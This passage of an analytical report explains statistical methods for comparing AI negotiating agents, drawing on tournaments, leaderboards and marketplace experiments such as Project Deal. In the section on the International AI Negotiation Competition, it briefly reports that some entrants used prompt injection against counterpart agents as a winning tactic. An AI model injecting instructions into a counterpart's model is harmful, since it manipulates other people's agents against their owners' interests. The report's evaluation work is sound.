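where $r_x$ is the correlation between the two ratings, $r_y$ is the correlation between the two outcomes, and $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between a rating and an outcome, which the model assumes is the same within and across parties. If $r_x$ and $r_y$ are both 0.5 and $r_{xy}$ is 0.3 (invented values), $b$ is 0.6. The formula fails when the parties' ratings are unrelated. Cooperation scores from earlier games would be roughly unrelated under random pairing, so they call for the APIM.

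### Fitting the model

The evaluator needs a trait score from interactions other than the ones under study. If those earlier interactions had uneven pairings, an actor effect from a round robin is a better score than the raw average. Random error in the score makes the estimated slope too small. If 74% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between agents, and the parties' traits are uncorrelated, the estimated slope will be about 74% of its true size.

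For an own outcome, the data need one row per party, with the counterpart's trait on the same row:

| Negotiation (invented) | Party | Own trait | Counterpart's trait | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1.2 | −0.4 | 58 |
| 1 | B | −0.4 | +1.2 | 71 |
| 2 | A | +1.2 | +0.3 | 66 |
| 2 | C | +0.3 | +1.2 | 69 |

The model must also specify which rows belong to the same negotiation, because their errors are correlated. A common method gives each pair a random intercept, but that assumes the correlation is positive. When one party's gain tends to be the other's loss, the correlation is negative. Columbia Public Health recommends estimating the correlation directly when parties are interchangeable.

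Ohio State University's *Actor-Partner Interdependence Model (APIM)*, a tutorial with R code, shows how much of that correlation the predictors can explain. Its two "parties" are the verbal and performance abilities of the same 204 children. The two sixth-grade scores correlated at 0.61. With both first-grade scores as predictors, the errors correlated at 0.31.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a party made a threat, the equation predicts the log-odds of a yes. Columbia Public Health recommends generalised estimating equations, which estimate average slopes and allow for correlation within pairs. It warns, however, that the method gives biased slopes with fewer than 50 pairs. A round robin of eight models has only 28 distinct pairs, and repeating the pairings doesn't add more.

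When the outcome is an agent's threats, Kenny's notes say never to add the counterpart's threats as a predictor in an APIM. If each party's threats provoke the other's, regressing one on the other can't separate the two effects. Estimating both effects requires a different model, in which each party's outcome affects the other's.

The standard model also assumes that each pair is independent of the others, which is plausible for married couples but false when the same agent negotiates hundreds of times. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore calculated standard errors that allow for correlated errors within each pair and within each negotiator.

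Correct standard errors can't make up for a shortage of agents. Eight models provide only eight values of the trait, so the correlation between trait scores and actor effects would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. A regression with seven different traits as predictors would usually fit all eight actor effects perfectly, so the fit would not be evidence that the traits matter.

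Testing many traits can produce false positives even with plenty of pairs. Kwon and colleagues tested five traits of each party against nine outcomes, or 90 slopes per dataset. In the dataset of people, seven slopes were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce four or five.

The agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' study had many different levels of warmth, but they all ran on GPT-4o mini, so the results are about prompts and may not apply to differences between models. The prompts also weren't randomly assigned. Entrants who wrote warm prompts may also have written clearer ones, in which case the estimated effect of warmth would include the effect of clarity. Cooperation scores have the same problem, since the more cooperative models might also be newer or more capable. Adding the counterpart's trait to the regression doesn't solve this problem.

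### Assigning the trait

An evaluator can avoid such confounding by assigning the trait in the agents' instructions. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting both parties' warmth and dominance and running every combination. This is hard to do with human negotiators because people interpret instructions differently and react to their counterparts.

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) did this with emotions in *Deal Me Maybe*. They assigned the buyer and the seller one of six states each (neutral, anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness), making 36 combinations. The agents haggled over 350 consumer products, and the researchers ran each case three times. In half the cases, the buyer could pay up to 20% more than the retail price. In the other half, the buyer's limit was 80% of the seller's cost, so there was no surplus. Five language models, all from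 2025 or earlier, each played every condition, so the design gives 378,000 negotiations in total.

| Emotion | Deal rate when the buyer has it | Deal rate when the seller has it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 5.9% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| Sadness | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.3% |

Every buyer emotion met every seller emotion equally often, so $r$ is zero and omitting the counterpart does not bias these plain averages. Half the cases had no surplus, so agents that kept to their limits could close at most 50%. The happy buyers closed 28.9% of all cases, which is up to 58% of the feasible deals.

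The buyer's emotion moved the deal rate by 28.5 points and the seller's by 12. Luca and colleagues partly attribute this difference to the rules of the game, which let only the buyer accept or reject. Compared with neutral, happiness nearly doubled the deal rate for buyers but slightly lowered it for sellers. A model that treated the parties as interchangeable would have hidden this difference by averaging the two effects.

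The buyer's and seller's emotions also interacted, but the direction of the interaction depends on the scale. Replacing an angry seller with a surprised one raised the deal rate from 17.6% to 34.2% with happy buyers, and from 0.03% to 1.48% with angry buyers. The increase was far larger with happy buyers in percentage points, but far larger with angry buyers in proportion to the starting rate.

In the deals they made, happy buyers got an average discount of 10.1% off the retail price and fearful buyers got 17.4%. But fearful buyers closed so few deals that, counting failed negotiations as a zero discount, they averaged about 0.6%, compared with 2.9% for happy buyers.

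Because Luca and colleagues assigned the emotions, the prompts caused these gaps, not differences in product type or model. A firm can therefore use the result to decide whether to tell its purchasing agent to sound cheerful, at least for these models bargaining with copies of themselves. The buyer and seller always ran on the same model, so it's unknown whether an angry buyer would fare as badly with a seller running on a different one.

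It is less clear that emotion itself was responsible. The published instruction for anger is to resist aggressive discount requests, which makes sense for a seller but hardly for a buyer. Luca and colleagues got similar deal rates when they gave the emotion without these instructions, so the wording was not the main cause. They report that seven human annotators agreed with the intended emotions 72% to 86% of the time. However, in a table with almost the same range, the figures are labelled as agreement about whether the buyer had accepted, rejected or continued. It is therefore uncertain how well people could recognise the emotions.

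Assigning a trait can also change more than that trait. When Kwon and colleagues prompted language models to be agreeable, they also changed how much the models valued an apology, one of the issues in the dispute. All three models they tested scored lower when prompted to be more agreeable. The score depended on what each agent valued, so the changed preferences may partly explain the lower scores.

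Even a clean assignment shows only the effect of the instruction. Vaccaro and Curhan caution that warm behaviour from a prompted agent need not reflect a stable disposition, and that moving a warmth setting from 60 to 70 may change behaviour by a different amount than moving it from 70 to 80. If a model is curt without being told to be, the effect of telling another model to be angry is weak evidence of how the curt model will perform. To predict that, the evaluator has to measure the curt model's conduct across many counterparts.

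### How much of an agent's effect the trait explains

The social relations model estimates how much of the variation in outcomes belongs to the agents. The APIM tests whether a particular trait accounts for it. The link between them is that each agent's effects can be split into a part the trait predicts and a remainder:

$$a_i = a x_i + u_i, \qquad p_i = p x_i + v_i$$

A standardised trait explains $a^2$ of the actor variance and $p^2$ of the partner variance. Suppose a large round robin gives an actor variance of 0.20 and a partner variance of 0.15, as shares of the total variance (invented values). If cooperation has an actor slope of $a = 0.10$ and a partner slope of $p = 0.30$, it explains 0.01 of the 0.20, or 5%, and 0.09 of the 0.15, or 60%. The cooperation score would predict well how an agent's counterparts do, but would be nearly useless for predicting how the agent itself does.

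An evaluator who has already run the round robin should therefore choose between those agents by their estimated actor effects, which include everything the trait misses. The trait is more useful for an agent that wasn't in the round robin. The evaluator could measure that agent's cooperation score in a few quick games and use the slopes to get a first estimate of its effects, with an error that depends on the variances of $u_i$ and $v_i$.

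## Reading the results of tournaments between AI agents

Most people who compare agents will read someone else's leaderboard, with one number per agent, instead of running a round robin themselves. To interpret that number, they need to know how the organisers calculated it from the results of individual meetings and what they left out.

### From meetings to a ranking

The simplest leaderboard averages each agent's scores over its opponents. In a complete round robin, that average comes close to the actor effect. If the pairings were uneven, it also depends on which opponents the agent faced.

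Rating models try to remove the mix. The best known, the *Bradley-Terry model*, gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

An agent has a 50% chance of beating an opponent of equal strength, a 73% chance if it leads by 1 in strength, and an 88% chance if it leads by 2. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if A and C have never met. An agent therefore gets less credit for beating weak opponents than for beating strong ones.

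The Bradley-Terry model gives the log-odds that agent $i$ beats agent $j$ as $\theta_i - \theta_j$. The social relations model uses $m + a_i + p_j + r_{ij}$ instead, so a Bradley-Terry rating assumes that $a_i = \theta_i$, that $p_j = -\theta_j$ and that every $r_{ij}$ is zero. When one side's win is the other's loss, the fixed-sum outcome already requires the partner effect to mirror the actor effect. But whether the relationship effects are zero depends on the agents, so that assumption can be false.

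Converting scores into wins and losses is a problem when one agent's gain need not be the other's loss. Suppose two agents each negotiate a job offer covering several issues, with a different counterpart (the scores are invented). Agent P earns 70 points and its counterpart earns 80, while agent Q earns 50 and its counterpart earns 40. Q's result counts as a win and P's as a loss, although P earned its owner 20 points more than Q did. A single strength rating can't describe an agent that does well and lets its counterparts do well too.

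Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, extended the Bradley-Terry model from wins to shares of the surplus. They had 13 language models negotiate a job offer with seven issues, a licence with two payments, and the price of an emergency clean-up after a storm. Each ordered pair met six times in each scenario. The model predicts the gap between the two agents' shares as

$$E[\text{share}_i - \text{share}_j] = \tanh\left(\frac{\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma x + \phi_s}{2}\right)$$

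Here $x$ is +1 if $i$ speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, $\gamma$ is the advantage of speaking first, and $\phi_s$ is the advantage of $i$'s role in scenario $s$. The function tanh keeps the gap between −1 and 1. In an invented example where one agent leads by 0.4 in strength, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and neither role has an advantage, the stronger agent gets 62% of the surplus when it speaks first and 57% when it speaks second.

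Zhu and colleagues estimate the models' ratings from all the matches at once. Unlike the Elo ratings used in chess, which change after every game, these ratings don't depend on the order of the games. The method also gives a margin of error for each rating. But it still assigns each model a single strength and has no term for effects specific to a pair of models.

OpenAI's GPT-5 led clearly in the price-only scenario. In the scenarios with several issues, the top models were too close to rank at first, but GPT-5 led there too after Zhu and colleagues added software that tracked the counterpart's preferences and planned each round.

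A rating based on shares doesn't reflect the size of the surplus. An agent that takes 60% of a $100 surplus gets $60, and one that takes half of $150 gets $75, but the first would rank higher. Zhu and colleagues measured total surplus separately, in a different job negotiation where each model faced a copy of itself. GPT-5 scored 0.960 on their scale, and pairs of MBA students scored 0.874. GPT-5's score comes from self-play, so it doesn't show how much surplus GPT-5 would create with a different counterpart.

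GPT-5 also negotiated directly against the students. In a property sale, it took 60.3% of the surplus over 68 negotiations. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, so a built-in advantage of about ten points for buyers would explain the whole result. In the seven-issue job negotiation, where the 40 negotiations were balanced between the two roles, the students took 53.8%, which was not significantly different from half.

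### Cycles and copies

Ratings can hide everything that matters about a set of agents. Suppose three agents have these invented win rates:

| Win rate of (invented) | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 50% |

Suppose three agents form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and each wins 50% of its matches overall. The Bradley-Terry model gives them equal strengths and predicts an even chance in every match, although every match is lopsided. The agents differ only in their relationship effects, which the model sets to zero. Playing more matches would make the equal ratings more precise but would not correct the predictions.

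Suppose an exact copy of A joins the tournament, winning half its matches against A and otherwise matching A's results. A's average stays at 50%. B now loses to two opponents instead of one, so its average falls to 36.7%, while C's rises to 63.3%, even though neither B nor C has changed. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the four agents puts C top, 0.83 ahead of B, and predicts that C will beat B 70% of the time, when it actually does so 10% of the time.

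Giving each family of models the weight of one model fixes this when the families are obvious. Equilibrium-based evaluation fixes it without anyone having to identify the families. The evaluator treats the choice of agent as a move in a larger game, with the results in the pairwise table as payoffs. The evaluator then looks for an *equilibrium*, a mixture of agents from which nobody could gain by switching. In the invented example, the equilibrium is one third each of A, B and C. If a copy of A enters, A and its copy split A's third, and every agent still wins 50% against the mixture.

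An agent's *regret* is how much less it earns against that mixture than the best available choice does. If a fourth agent won 60% against A, 30% against B and 45% against C, it would average 45% against the mixture. The best choice averages 50%, so the fourth agent's regret would be 5 points.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to agents dividing a set of items that each party valued differently. The study tested nine variants of language models, along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple rule-based ones. Besides regret, it measured total value and whether either party would have preferred the other's share. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of total value and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in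 the Gemini and Claude models that might not have appeared in a tournament without such an opponent.

Equilibrium weights are calculated from the game's payoffs, however, so they may not match the mix of counterparts an agent will meet. If all of a firm's suppliers use A, the firm should choose C, whatever the equilibrium mixture. A game can also have several equilibria, and each depends on every cell in the table, including those with few runs.

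### Who takes the larger share

The bargaining tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues makes it possible to check whether one number per agent is enough. These are the buyers' average shares of the surplus in completed deals, including self-play:

| Buyer | From o3 | From GPT-4.1 | From Gemini 2.5 Pro | From Gemini 2.5 Flash | From DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3% | 55.5% | 33.4% | 53.0% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
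| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8% | 49.9% | 36.6% | 50.6% | 58.3% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5% | 40.4% | 26.5% | 37.3% | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 38.9% | 23.4% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 26.8% | 16.8% | 29.8% | 36.5% | 24.3% |

Adding one effect for each buyer and one for each seller reproduces all 25 shares to within 4.1 points. The seller accounts for 60% of the variation in the table, the buyer for 39% and the particular pairing for less than 2%, so a reader can safely correct an agent's average here for the mix of partners it faced. GPT-4.1 averages 34.0% as a buyer, but a firm that uses it to buy from suppliers that all use o3 should expect about 20%. The effects predict 19.9% for that pairing, and the actual share was 19.6%.

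Averaging an agent's results as buyer and seller into a single number would hide differences between the roles. DeepSeek-V3 took 10.7 percentage points more of the surplus than Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer and 8.1 points less as a seller, but their averages across both roles were close, at 42.3% and 41.0%.

The supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also swapped roles. A buyer who privately knew whether demand was high or low negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller. Among its 9,840 negotiations were matches between the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with 240 negotiations in each combination of buyer and seller. Together with the self-play results, these give the buyer's share in nine pairings:

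| Buyer | From GPT-5.2 | From Gemini 3 Pro | From Qwen3-Max | Average without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% | 60.2% |

Gemini ranks first among buyers in the final column, but Qwen got more than Gemini from every seller. Gemini's average is higher because it includes purchases from Qwen, by far the weakest seller, while Qwen's average leaves out its purchases from itself. With only three models, leaving out self-pairings is enough to reverse the top two places.

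*When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes a model's bargaining advantage as relational, not intrinsic, partly because results in self-play differ so much from results against other developers' models. If "relational" means that particular pairs behave unusually, the table gives little support for that, because one buyer effect and one seller effect per model reproduce all nine shares to within 2.6 points. These effects also explain most of Qwen's 91.4% in self-play, which could be mistaken for a strong preference for buyers. The average share is 60.7%, Qwen's weakness as a seller adds about 18 points, and its skill as a buyer adds about 10.

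The results also show no cycle in which Gemini beats GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 beats Qwen, and Qwen beats Gemini. When Gemini bought from GPT-5.2, it got 11.3 points more than GPT-5.2 got when buying from Gemini. GPT-5.2's advantage over Qwen, measured the same way, was 7.3 points. If each model has a single overall strength, Gemini's advantage over Qwen should be the sum of these, 18.6 points, which is close to the actual 17.8.

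The prompt told each agent how quickly a deal would lose value for each side as the rounds passed, and this setting mattered more than the choice of model. In the matches between developers, the buyer's average share was 46.1% when the deal lost value much faster for the buyer, and 80.6% when it lost value much faster for the seller. A tournament that used only one of these settings would have reported very different shares depending on which it used.

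Vaccaro and colleagues' International AI Negotiation Competition had a much larger pool. Its 253 participants wrote prompts for agents that bargained over a chair's price, a tenancy and a job offer. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed, the value it created, its counterpart's satisfaction and the number of turns it took.

Warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in the deals they made, but more overall in the tenancy and job negotiations, because fewer of their negotiations failed. Their ranking therefore depends on how one counts failed negotiations.

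Vaccaro and colleagues chose the number of negotiations by resampling the results of a preliminary round to simulate 1,000 competitions at each of several sizes. Between 100 and 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same prompt to win at least 95% of the time. This shows that the winner would probably win again against the same entrants, but not that it would beat new ones.

All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini. Some strategies used *prompt injection*, which means writing messages that a counterpart's model will treat as instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues list it among the effective tactics that established negotiation theory doesn't explain. A message that manipulates GPT-4o mini could earn points from nearly every opponent in this competition but fail against agents running on a different model.

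### Deals that depend on the pairing

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, a simple sum of buyer and seller effects fits deal rates less well than it fits surplus shares. Where a surplus existed, the 25 pairings closed 93.9% of their negotiations on average. The buyer accounts for 67% of the variation between pairings, the seller for 12%, and the particular combination of the two, together with chance, for the remaining 21%. Each pairing covered 400 such negotiations, so chance explains only about a sixth of that 21%.

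This bears on the finding in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* that most models closed more deals with their own family. DeepSeek-V3 seems to do the same in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. As a buyer it closed 97.0% of its negotiations with its own copy, while its general effects predict 92.5%. The table compares the actual and predicted rates for all five sellers:

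| DeepSeek-V3 buying from | Seller's average share of the surplus | Deal rate | Predicted from general effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.0% | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 87.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | 97.0% | 92.5% |

As a buyer, DeepSeek-V3 closed fewer deals than predicted with the two most demanding sellers and more with the other three, regardless of which company made them. The least demanding seller was another copy of DeepSeek-V3. A buyer that walks away from hard bargaining will therefore appear to favour its own model family if the sellers in that family are less demanding.

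The other models show no general family effect either. When the two OpenAI models dealt with each other, and when the two Gemini models did, their deal rates averaged 0.8 percentage points below what their general effects predict, a gap small enough to be chance.

A real family effect could also arise without models recognising others in their family. Models trained on similar text may produce similar price estimates for the same product, and so start closer together. They may also write offers in a form that models in the same family parse more reliably. To test whether a family effect exists at all, an evaluator should subtract the general effects of both agents before comparing own-family pairs with the rest, using log-odds when deal rates are near 100%.

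### Rivals, errors and time limits

An agent's score can also depend on agents it never bargains with. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine bargaining programs as both shippers and carriers in a simulated freight market. Every shipper bargained over price with every carrier at the same time. A matching procedure then assigned each shipper at most one carrier, favouring low prices for shippers and high prices for carriers, and unmatched agents scored zero.

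The nine programs first met in 400 negotiations with full rosters. In two further conditions, one side had only seven programs, and the pair left out rotated through all 36 possibilities so that no program gained an advantage from which two were absent. One program, trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, its match rate fell from 62% to 16%. With seven shippers for nine carriers, the average carrier could still have matched up to 78% of the time, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the drop. The program was losing customers to the other carriers, an effect that neither the social relations model nor a Bradley-Terry rating includes.

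De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then entered nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The models lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. But a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters matched only 2.5% of the time because its answers hit a 90-second limit on a single workstation, so its score reflects the hardware more than its bargaining. The researchers work for a freight technology company and built the programs for this market, so the result may not extend to larger language models with more time, or to markets for which nobody has built a specialised program.

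Opponents' mistakes can inflate a score in the same way. *MindGames* (2026) reports on a competition that included Secret Mafia, a game in which a hidden minority tries to survive while the other players vote to remove suspects. Errors by the opponents still in the game could dominate the ranking. In an invented example, two equally skilled agents each play 100 games and win half of the games that are played out properly. One agent wins 30 games because an opponent makes an illegal move, so it finishes with 30 + 35 = 65 wins. The other wins only 10 that way and finishes with 10 + 45 = 55. Playing more games will shrink this gap if the organisers assign opponents at random, but not if one agent keeps meeting error-prone opponents.

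### A checklist for reading a leaderboard

1. Look for the full table of pairings. If the organisers publish only ratings, nobody outside can check for cycles or correct for a different mix of opponents.
2. Compare the ratings' predictions with the actual results of each pair. If the misses are much larger than chance would produce, the ranking won't hold for those pairs.
3. Count the families of models in the pool, and see whether dropping one changes the order of the others.
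4. Find each agent's results separately for each role, and check that it played both roles, and spoke first, equally often. A firm that only buys should read only the buyers' results.
5. Find out what the score rewards. A win, a share of the surplus and an amount of money can put the same agents in different orders.
6. Check how failed negotiations count, and whether any of the cases had no surplus.
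7. Ask how many wins came from illegal moves, timeouts or forfeits, and recalculate without them.
8. Check whether the margin of error allows for new opponents or only for more games against the same ones.
9. Weight the pairings to match the counterparts the agent will really face. If none of them resembles anyone in the pool, the leaderboard can suggest which agents to test, but not which one to choose.

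## Comparing agents in marketplaces where partners are not assigned

Tournament organisers decide who meets whom, so the full table shows each agent's pairings. In an online marketplace, agents look for partners, turn some away and lose others to rivals, and the log usually records only the conversations that took place. Two equally skilled agents can therefore end up with very different mixes of partners. Whether an evaluator should correct for the difference depends on what caused it.

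### Why partner mixes differ

The most direct reason agents end up with different counterparts is their own search. If one buying agent messages three sellers and another messages thirty, the second can pick the most obliging from a larger group. Refusals have a similar effect, because an agent that drops every conversation after a poor opening offer will be left with mostly reasonable counterparts in its record.

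The platform also affects which agents deal with each other, through its search results and the order in which offers arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market where assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses such as restaurants and contractors. At the start, an assistant doesn't know which businesses can meet a request or at what price, and the service agents don't know the customer's budget. The assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives order proposals and pays for one.

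Magentic Marketplace reports that every model tested had a severe bias towards the first proposal, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Suppose two service agents make equally good offers to the same customers, and an assistant is ten times as likely to take the first proposal as the second. A service agent that answers first 80% of the time would then win 0.8 × 10/11 + 0.2 × 1/11, or about 75%, of the orders, possibly only because it runs on a faster server.

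Bansal and colleagues also found that the best models came close to the greatest possible benefit only under ideal search conditions, and that performance fell sharply as the market grew. One assistant's results in a small market are therefore not comparable with another's in a large one.

Reputation also affects which partners an agent meets. Elfenbein lists negotiators' expectations of each other among the ways they shape each other's behaviour. If buyers expect a selling agent never to lower its price, those who like to haggle will go elsewhere, and the agent will meet mostly buyers who accept the first price. The owner's goods and budget matter for the same reason. An agent selling a popular phone will attract many buyers whatever its skill, and an agent with $20 to spend can't bargain for a $100 bicycle.

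Finally, badly served counterparts leave. Suppose an agent starts with 500 easy and 500 hard counterparts and, like agents A and B in the opening example, closes deals with 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Counterparts that get a deal return for the next round, and the rest leave for good.

| Round (invented) | Easy counterparts | Hard counterparts | Deals | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
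| 1 | 500 | 500 | 700 | 70% |
| 2 | 450 | 250 | 530 | 76% |
| 3 | 405 | 125 | 427 | 81% |

The agent's deal rate rises by 11 points in three rounds, even though its behavior never changes and it makes fewer deals each round. An evaluator who saw only the rates would think the agent was learning.

### When choosing partners well counts

An evaluator can split the gap between two agents into a part due to conduct and a part due to partner mix. Write $w_{ik}$ for the share of agent $i$'s meetings that are with counterparts of type $k$, and $q_{ik}$ for its deal rate with that type. Then the gap between agents $i$ and $j$ is

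$$\bar{y}_i - \bar{y}_j = \sum_k \bar{w}_k (q_{ik} - q_{jk}) + \sum_k \bar{q}_k (w_{ik} - w_{jk})$$

where $\bar{w}_k$ and $\bar{q}_k$ are averages over the two agents. In the opening example, agent C closed 95% of easy and 60% of hard negotiations but met easy counterparts only 20% of the time, and A closed 90% and 50% but met easy counterparts 80% of the time. The conduct part is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 points in C's favour. The mix part is 92.5 × (−0.6) + 55 × 0.6 = −22.5 points. Together they give the 15 points by which C trails A.

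Whether A deserves credit for the 22.5 points depends on how it got its easy counterparts and what its next owner will use it for. If A found them by searching harder, and the next owner will let it search, the points are part of A's value to that owner. If A got them because the platform listed it first or its previous owner had better goods, A won't bring that advantage to its next owner.

Skill at avoiding hard counterparts also doesn't help an owner who can't avoid them. A manufacturer that needs a part made by only two firms has to deal with both, however difficult they are. When A takes the easy counterparts, it leaves the hard ones to other agents. A's owner may not mind, but the marketplace's operator should, because replacing every agent with a copy of A would not create more easy counterparts.

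We can therefore define two effects of replacing one agent with another. For both, the new agent has the same goods, budget, reputation and listing position as the old one. The *total effect* is the change in results when the new agent finds its own partners. The *conduct effect* is the change when it also has the same partners as the old one.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that randomised which agent represented each person but let the agents choose their own partners. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then traded the employees' real belongings with each other on Slack without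 consulting anybody.

The researchers ran four copies of the market with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Agents took turns in random order, so answering faster gave no advantage. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees exchanged the goods after it ended. That market produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Participants did not know which market was real until they had finished a survey.

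These are the main differences between the two models. The last column is the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
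| Price of 44 items sold once by each model | +$3.64 | 0.011 |

The estimate for deals compares each person's results across the two mixed markets, so differences between people's goods or instructions can't explain it. It uses only people who had a different model in each of those markets, and Anthropic counted 28 of them when it reported the survey. The sale estimate suggests that most of the extra deals were purchases. Each person listed about 8.3 items, so a 6.6-percentage-point rise in the chance of selling each one would account for about 0.55 of the 2.07 extra deals.

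The two price effects in the middle of the table come from a single regression on all 782 completed deals:

$$\text{price} = \text{item} + \text{market} + s \times \text{Opus seller} + b \times \text{Opus buyer} + \text{error}$$

"Item" is a separate constant for each item, so the regression compares an item's price only with its own price in another market. "Market" is a constant for each of the four markets. The estimates are $s$ = +$2.68 and $b$ = −$2.45, both substantial because the typical item sold for $12. The largest gaps were much bigger. A broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

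### The raw price gap and the adjusted one

When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18. When Opus sold to Opus, it was $18.63. Taken at face value, having Haiku as a buyer cost people $5.55 a deal, more than twice the adjusted figure of $2.45. The averages for all four combinations in the mixed markets help to explain the difference:

| Average price | Opus buyer | Haiku buyer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
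| Opus seller | $18.63 (115 deals) | $24.18 (93 deals) | $5.55 |
| Haiku seller | $18.84 (104 deals) | $19.69 (52 deals) | $0.85 |

With Haiku as the seller, the gap between the buyers almost disappears. The regression estimates one buyer effect across both kinds of seller, so its $2.45 is much closer to the mean of the two gaps, $3.20. Part of the difference therefore comes from quoting only the top row.

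The goods also differed between the cells. The mean price across all deals was $20.05, far above the median of $12, so a few expensive items pulled the averages up. Replacing one $20 item with a $120 item among the 93 deals between Opus sellers and Haiku buyers would have raised their average by more than a dollar. Skewed prices with that mean and median typically have a standard deviation of about $27, which gives the $5.55 gap a standard error of nearly $4. The regression removes most of this noise by comparing each item with itself, and the p-value of its buyer effect implies a standard error of about $1.

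Opus may also be especially good at getting high prices out of Haiku. The regression has no term for such a relationship effect. Adding one for deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer would test for it, but the estimate would be rough because there are so few repeated sales of the same item.

### Which deals happened, and who lost them

Anthropic cautions that the completed deals were not random, and that the price effects may be too large if Opus agents sought out better opportunities. Suppose five people want a bicycle and one would pay far more than the others. A seller's agent that finds this buyer will get a higher price even if it haggles no better than any other agent. The item constants can't remove this advantage, because only the buyer has changed. Finding the keen buyer is a real gain for the owner, but the seller's $2.68 therefore combines search with haggling and can't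 be read as a pure conduct effect.

Selection can also hide part of an agent's advantage, because any average over completed deals leaves out the failed ones. If Haiku sold an item only when an eager buyer turned up, and Opus also sold it to hesitant buyers, Opus's completed deals would include lower-priced sales that Haiku would never have made.

The 2.07 extra deals are hard to interpret for a different reason. Each item could sell only once in each market, so an Opus agent that bought a lamp left one fewer for everybody else. The comparison between Opus and Haiku users counts that twice, as a deal gained on one side and a deal lost on the other. If all the extra deals came at the expense of Haiku users, giving everybody Opus would leave the total number of deals unchanged.

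The four markets' deal totals give a rough check on whether Opus's extra deals were new or would otherwise have gone to other people. About 35 people in each mixed market had Haiku. If the extra deals were all new, upgrading those people to Opus would add about 70 deals per market. The all-Opus markets averaged 209 deals and the mixed markets 182, a difference of only 27, which would suggest that many of the extra deals were not new. But the two all-Opus markets, which had identical set-ups, produced 186 and 232 deals, a gap of 46, so four markets are too few to settle the question.

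The people Haiku represented mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that chance could easily produce. Ranking agents by their owners' ratings would therefore have missed a difference that shows up in prices.

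### The model and the person it represents

An agent's results in a marketplace also depend on its owner's instructions, and owners who write good instructions may be the ones who pay for good models. Suppose model M1 sells an item for $22 with one owner's instructions and $16 with another's, while M2 sells it for $20 and $14. M1 gets $2 more than M2 with either owner's instructions. But if the first owner uses M1 and the second uses M2, the difference in their sale prices is $8.

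In an experimental marketplace, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had different people write prompts for agents that negotiated on their behalf, all using the same model. Qian and colleagues report that, despite the shared model, results varied more between these agents than between people negotiating for themselves. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the agents inherited and amplified the differences between their owners. An evaluator who compared two of these agents without knowing that they shared a model could easily have taken them for different models.

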